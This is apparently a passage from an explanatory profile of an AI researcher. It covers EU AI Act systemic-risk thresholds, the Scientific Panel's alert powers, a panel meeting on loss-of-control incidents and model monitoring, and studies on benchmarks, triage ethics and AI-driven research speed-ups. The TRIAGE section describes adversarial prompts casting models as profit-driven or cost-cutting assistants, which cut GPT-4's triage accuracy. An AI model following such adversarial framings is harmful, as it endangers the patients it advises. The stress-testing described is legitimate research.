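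The problem with a moving standard is that a model does not become safer when its competitors improve. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon when it was the best in the world can still do so two years later, when the law may no longer count it as advanced. The argument that it adds little danger also holds only if the stronger models are equally easy to misuse. Often they aren't, because the leading companies add safeguards. An attacker whom the best model refuses to help will look for the best model that doesn't refuse, which could well come from a company in sixteenth or thirtieth place.

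The chapter gives some support to a broader scope. Its recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, and under them signatories should also consider how adoption and research are likely to develop. A company well behind the frontier also wouldn't always carry the full compliance burden, because the chapter makes concessions for smaller firms and for models about as safe as ones already assessed.

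The chairs seem right that a fixed amount of computation is a poor test of which models belong in the category. It can also miss models that matter, as the case of DeepSeek R1 suggested. But their four remedies are not equally good. Raising the threshold would remove the presumption from every model below the new level, including those with the weakest safeguards. A quick procedure for contesting the presumption would at least require each company to present evidence about its own model.

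### The requests in 2026 and the Scientific Panel

A year later the threshold was still 10^25, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. The European Commission can designate models on grounds other than computation, but the Act allowed this from the start, so it is hardly a response to the chairs.

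Some of the Commission's other work comes close to what the chairs wanted. The Signatory Taskforce lets the AI Office discuss compliance with companies, which partly serves as continuing guidance. The expert forum of April 2026 assessed where frontier AI was heading, but it is a group of outside experts concerned with Europe's competitiveness, whereas the chairs had asked for permanent technical staff inside the Office. None of this shows whether the Commission has met the requests for regular updates, a whistleblower channel or more staff.

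The Scientific Panel is the most substantial new source of expertise. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026 to renewable two-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Samwald is one of two Austrians on the panel, and his fellow chair Yoshua Bengio is also a member. The panel advises the AI Office on which models pose systemic risk and how to evaluate them, and it can help national authorities that ask for support.

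The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and the reasons for concern. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model and request measures from the provider. It can also designate the model as posing systemic risk, which subjects the provider to the duties in Article 55. This matters to the dispute over scope because, if the threshold were raised, the panel could still flag a dangerous model below it, provided a member noticed the model.

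Samwald can't do any of this alone. An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes if all 60 members take part. A third of the members, or 20 people, must agree before the panel can ask the Commission to request documents from a provider, and the AI Office can refuse. Members can also help evaluate models, and the panel pays those who take on specific tasks as rapporteurs or contributors. According to the Future of Life Institute, members may not take instructions from anyone, must publish their interests and must keep what they learn confidential. The panel publishes its opinions and recommendations, so Samwald's work there may add to the public record, though again mostly in joint texts.

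On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models. It also discussed how well people can monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The European Commission announced the topics but not who attended or what the panel concluded. Control of autonomous systems was one of the two risks Samwald named in 2024.

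## What has his research found about testing AI and using it in biomedicine?

Samwald has published more about AI as a researcher than as a public figure. The papers most relevant here all have co-authors. Three are about how to test models, and one estimates how much AI could speed up biomedical research.

### Tests that wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which developers use to compare models. It is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer tells them apart. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) studied how common saturation is. Samwald designed and supervised the study and wrote major parts of the paper, so it is the most clearly his own of the four papers. The other co-authors were Kathrin Blagec and Jan Brauner.

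The team covered 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks in computer vision and language processing, using data from the public repository Papers With Code. Many benchmarks had hardly any results, but 654 had enough for the team to plot how the record score rose over time. Some benchmarks have several kinds of score, so this produced 1,079 curves, which a program then grouped by shape. In 460 of them, the record rose fairly steadily. In 378, or 35%, it came close to its highest value early and then barely moved. In the other 241, it stayed flat for a long time and then jumped.

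To compare progress on very different tests, Samwald and his colleagues divided each improvement by the total improvement between the first record and the last. If a record went from 50% to 70% and ended at 75%, the first step would count as 0.8 and the second as 0.2. They therefore didn't have to work out the best achievable score for thousands of tests, but this method treats the last record as the ceiling. A test that researchers abandoned at 60% can look much like one that models have mastered. Samwald and his colleagues acknowledge that a flat curve can mean stalled technology or lost interest as well as a real ceiling. The 35% figure is rough for these reasons and because the repository held, by their estimate, only about a third of all record results. Gaps that large could make gradual progress look sudden.

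A newer study has a stricter definition. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, point out that Ott and colleagues described patterns but gave no numerical test for saturation. Their own index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the statistical uncertainty of that gap:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

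Saturation index = exp(−R²)

Suppose a test has 10,000 questions. The calculation uses the square root of that number, 100, so that very large tests don't dominate the results. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 80%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, R is 2 and the index is about 0.02. If the fifth-best model instead scores 88%, the index is about 0.82, which counts as high saturation.

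Of 60 widely used language benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Older tests tended to be more saturated, though the simple trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the benchmarks were private. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. The count of 29 is also sensitive to how much weight the formula gives to test size. Changing that weight left the ranking of the benchmarks similar but moved about four in five to a different category. Comparing 29 of 60 with the 35% from 2022 does not show that saturation is increasing, since the two studies measured different things on different tests.

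Both studies bear on risk assessment. If every leading model gets nearly full marks on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, the test can't show whether the newest one is more dangerous. The sudden jumps matter just as much, because a company whose model fails such a test can't assume that the next model will be only slightly better. Any influence of Samwald's work on the Code's demand for state-of-the-art model evaluations is conjecture. Ott and colleagues did not study dangerous capabilities, and they cite several earlier papers that raise the same concerns about benchmarks.

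Samwald and his colleagues recommended tests that cover many tasks, report several scores and reflect what users need. An earlier study by the same group had found that medical benchmarks largely missed what clinicians wanted from AI. No benchmarks existed for some of the most urgent needs, such as help with documentation and administration.

### Principles and how models respond to them

A single score is of little use for judging a long answer to an open question. Hebenstreit, Praas and Samwald (2023) looked for more general standards in *A collection of principles for guiding and evaluating large language models*. They collected 220 principles from 30 documents on subjects including AI safety, explainability, human critical thinking and the draft AI Act, and condensed them to 37. Under these principles, answers should express appropriate confidence, cite sources that contain the evidence,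 and not be needlessly evasive. Ethics accounted for 79 of the original principles but only 6 of the final ones.

The researchers asked 66 experts to rate the list, and 7 replied. Most principles got a median rating of "important" or "very important", but ratings for some ranged from "not important" to "very important". Seven replies are weak evidence of what the field thinks. The researchers call the work preliminary and say they chose the final set by their own judgement.

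They hoped developers could use such principles to train models and to make them criticise their own answers. But they warned of "significant uncertainty" about whether a model trained or instructed this way would follow the principles, and said the approach could be only one part of a wider strategy.

An experiment the following year gave some support to this caution. In *TRIAGE*, Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald (2024) tested whether models could sort casualties after a bombing at a football stadium. They took 87 patient descriptions, along with the official answers, from training materials for medical professionals. The model had to place each patient in one of four categories: minor injuries, treatment that can wait, immediate treatment, or unlikely to survive. Many earlier ethics benchmarks used invented scenarios and took their answers from paid online workers, who often disagreed.

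The team tested six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They used three descriptions of the categories, one neutral, one based on what the doctor would do, and one based on what would happen to the patient. They also tested the models with no added prompt and with each of four prompts. One prompt told the model to follow moral duties, and another told it to maximise overall well-being. The other two were adversarial and told it to act as a profit-driven doctor's assistant or a cost-cutting healthcare assistant.

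Neutral wording worked best, and the ethical prompts either made no difference or made the answers worse. The paper's estimates, converted into probabilities, imply that GPT-4 would classify a typical patient correctly about 78% of the time with no added prompt, 59% with the prompt about well-being and 33% as the profit-driven assistant. As the profit-driven assistant, Claude 3 Opus fell only from about 75% to 70%. All the models except the small Mistral 7B consistently did better than the 25% expected from guessing, even with adversarial prompts.

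When the commercial models made mistakes, they mostly gave patients too much care, while the two open models more often gave too little. Kirch and colleagues consider too little care the more serious error. That is right for the individual patient, but triage exists because there are not enough doctors, so treating one patient unnecessarily can lead to another's death.

They also conclude that the models understand moral values well, which goes further than the results allow. Much of triage is applying rules about breathing, pulse and whether the patient can follow commands, so a model could get a case right by knowing the protocol, without weighing anything morally. Some of the training material was public, so models may have already seen the answers. A choice between four categories also doesn't show how a model would behave in a longer exchange with a frightened doctor, or in any field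 other than emergency medicine. The models are now several generations old.

TRIAGE's method probably does carry over to risk assessment. A company that tests its model with only one wording may get an overly favorable result, and the model that does best in normal conditions may not hold up best under attack. There is no public evidence that TRIAGE influenced the Code, and triage is not among the risks that every signatory must assess.

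Samwald has also proposed using a second system, a "safeguard AI", to check medical models' answers. In *Safeguards for biomedical language models*, an undated Medical University of Vienna description of student projects, he suggests that this system should list an answer's shortcomings and give it a trust score. The main model could then revise the answer, and the user would make the final decision. This could save doctors time, provided the second system doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. The document contains no test results. A review by Ahn (2026), *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, finds clinical uses of AI agents most defensible when people oversee the agents and the agents rely on validated calculators, curated tools or official guidelines.

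### How much faster could biomedical research go?

The most ambitious of the four papers is a study of research acceleration by Konstantin Hebenstreit, Constantin Convalexius, Stephan Reichl, Stefan Huber, Christoph Bock and Samwald. It came out as a preprint in August 2025 and in *Scientific Reports* in January 2026.

They divide a research project into nine tasks: reviewing the literature, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, getting ethical approval, carrying out the experiments, analysing data, interpreting results, writing the paper and publishing it. They class carrying out the experiments as physical work and the other eight tasks as cognitive. They consider three levels of AI: none, "next-level" systems that still need a lot of human help, and "maximum-level" systems that do expert work with little or no supervision.

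To estimate the speed of each level, they collected 20 figures from 16 publications. Most were either below 3x or far higher. They used the lower group to estimate that current AI can double the speed of physical and cognitive work, and the higher group to estimate that future AI could speed up physical work 25 times and cognitive work 100 times.

The authors call the higher estimates conservative because they lie towards the bottom of the upper group or below it, but that group consists of showcase results. The figure of 100x rests on three systems, one of which wrote an encyclopedia-style article in 8 minutes, while human editors reported taking 10 to 40 hours. The figures for physical work include a laboratory company's claims about its own service and an anecdote about a PhD student. Even the estimate of 2x for current cognitive work draws partly on studies of consultants, professional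 writers and programmers.

The more useful part of the paper is a simple formula:

Total time = (time that AI can shorten ÷ speed-up) + time that it cannot shorten

A 100-week project might consist of 60 weeks of cognitive work and 40 weeks of physical work. If AI could speed up all of it at the maximum rates, the project would take 60 ÷ 100 + 40 ÷ 25 = 2.2 weeks. But if 20 of the physical weeks were spent waiting for cells to grow or a treatment to take effect, and AI couldn't shorten that wait, the project would take 21.4 weeks.

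| Assumption | Weeks left | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum rates, nothing fixed | 2.2 | about 45x |
| Maximum rates, 20 weeks of biological waiting | 21.4 | about 4.7x |
| Current rate of 2x, 20 weeks of biological waiting | 60 | about 1.7x |
| Maximum rates, 20 weeks of biological waiting and 17 of peer review | 38.2 | about 2.6x |

The last row assumes that journals don't change. Peer review took 17 weeks in one study cited in the paper, although another found that reviewers spend only about six hours on each review. The paper's own example has less waiting, 3 months out of 36, so its speed-up is larger, at 10x.

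They also asked eight biomedical researchers about projects each had led, which lasted six years on average. All seven who answered the question on experiment design thought a 100x gain was too high. Seven of the eight thought the same about forming hypotheses, and seven thought 25x was too high for carrying out experiments. The researchers found large gains more plausible for ethical approval and writing papers. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people "simply takes a definite time". Another, who had spent a year optimising the wrong thing, suspected that a robotic laboratory could waste money even faster.

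The survey covered only eight experts, and they saw the study's figures before giving their opinions, which may have pulled their answers towards those figures. Hebenstreit and colleagues also overstate one result in the preprint's abstract, where they write that all the experts considered the scientific community's assimilation of new tools a critical bottleneck. Two of the eight called it only a moderate limit, and the survey question was about how fast scientists could absorb and verify a large volume of new findings, which is a different problem from adopting tools.

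The authors want public funding for laboratories and access to models, and they want institutions to train scientists to supervise AI and check its results. They think AI could do much of the checking in peer review and ethical approval, leaving people to set standards and handle difficult cases. This view is more hopeful than Samwald's mission statement, where he worries that AI could break down such processes. The authors also warn that research could become more uniform if everyone relies on the same few models.

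### Evidence from 2026

No controlled study seems to have measured how much AI speeds up whole biomedical projects. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) notes this gap for AI-assisted research in general and relies instead on studies of programming and customer support, much as the Vienna team had to. An overall gain of 2x therefore remains a reasonable guess.

For cognitive work, AI's reliability is more of a problem than its speed. In *BixBench3*, Koch and Hinks (2026) gave AI agents the raw data from published biology studies to analyse. The agents needed an average of 6.8 hours and $43 per task, far less than a scientist would. But they scored 0.36 on tasks with less than 100 gigabytes of data and 0.10 on larger ones, and did worse when an analysis had more steps. A scientist who has to find and fix the errors loses much of the time saved.

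Laboratory results are more encouraging, though most of them don't measure time. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 made a method of copying DNA 79 times more efficient. The gain was in yield, and people still did the laboratory work. GPT-5 also helped to design and run more than 36,000 protein experiments with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The outcome beat the previous best result by 40%, but Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautions that AI was not responsible for the whole gain. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, describes an AI drug company that got faster by reorganising its animal facility and having protocols approved in advance.

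The formula is more reliable than the numbers Hebenstreit and colleagues put into it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to human insight. If 10% of scientific work consists of ideas that have to come one after another, the overall speed-up can't exceed about 10-fold, however fast the rest becomes. Hebenstreit and colleagues treat forming hypotheses as work that AI can speed up 100-fold. If neither that 10% nor the biological waiting in their example can be sped up, the limit falls to between five- and six-fold.

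Their main example of current progress is a company's report that AI helped it get from discovery to a candidate drug for lung fibrosis in 18 months instead of at least five to six years. The drug has since progressed to Phase 2 trials, and the authors list clinical trials among the things that AI cannot shorten beyond a certain limit.

### Could AI speed up misuse too?

The acceleration study contains only two sentences of advice on preventing misuse, and no estimate of how much AI would help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Its figures can't provide that estimate because they cover trained scientists with proper laboratories, while much of the concern about misuse is about people without scientific training or a proper laboratory.

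In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (about five). With so few people finishing, the trial could hardly have detected a modest effect. The organisers' own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports that the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps, though the overall trend was not statistically significant.

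Yet by early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A company that relied on such a benchmark alone could badly overestimate how much its model would help a beginner. The Code allows companies to run human uplift studies like this trial, but an eight-week experiment is hard to fit in before a release, and the models tested in this one are already more than a year old.
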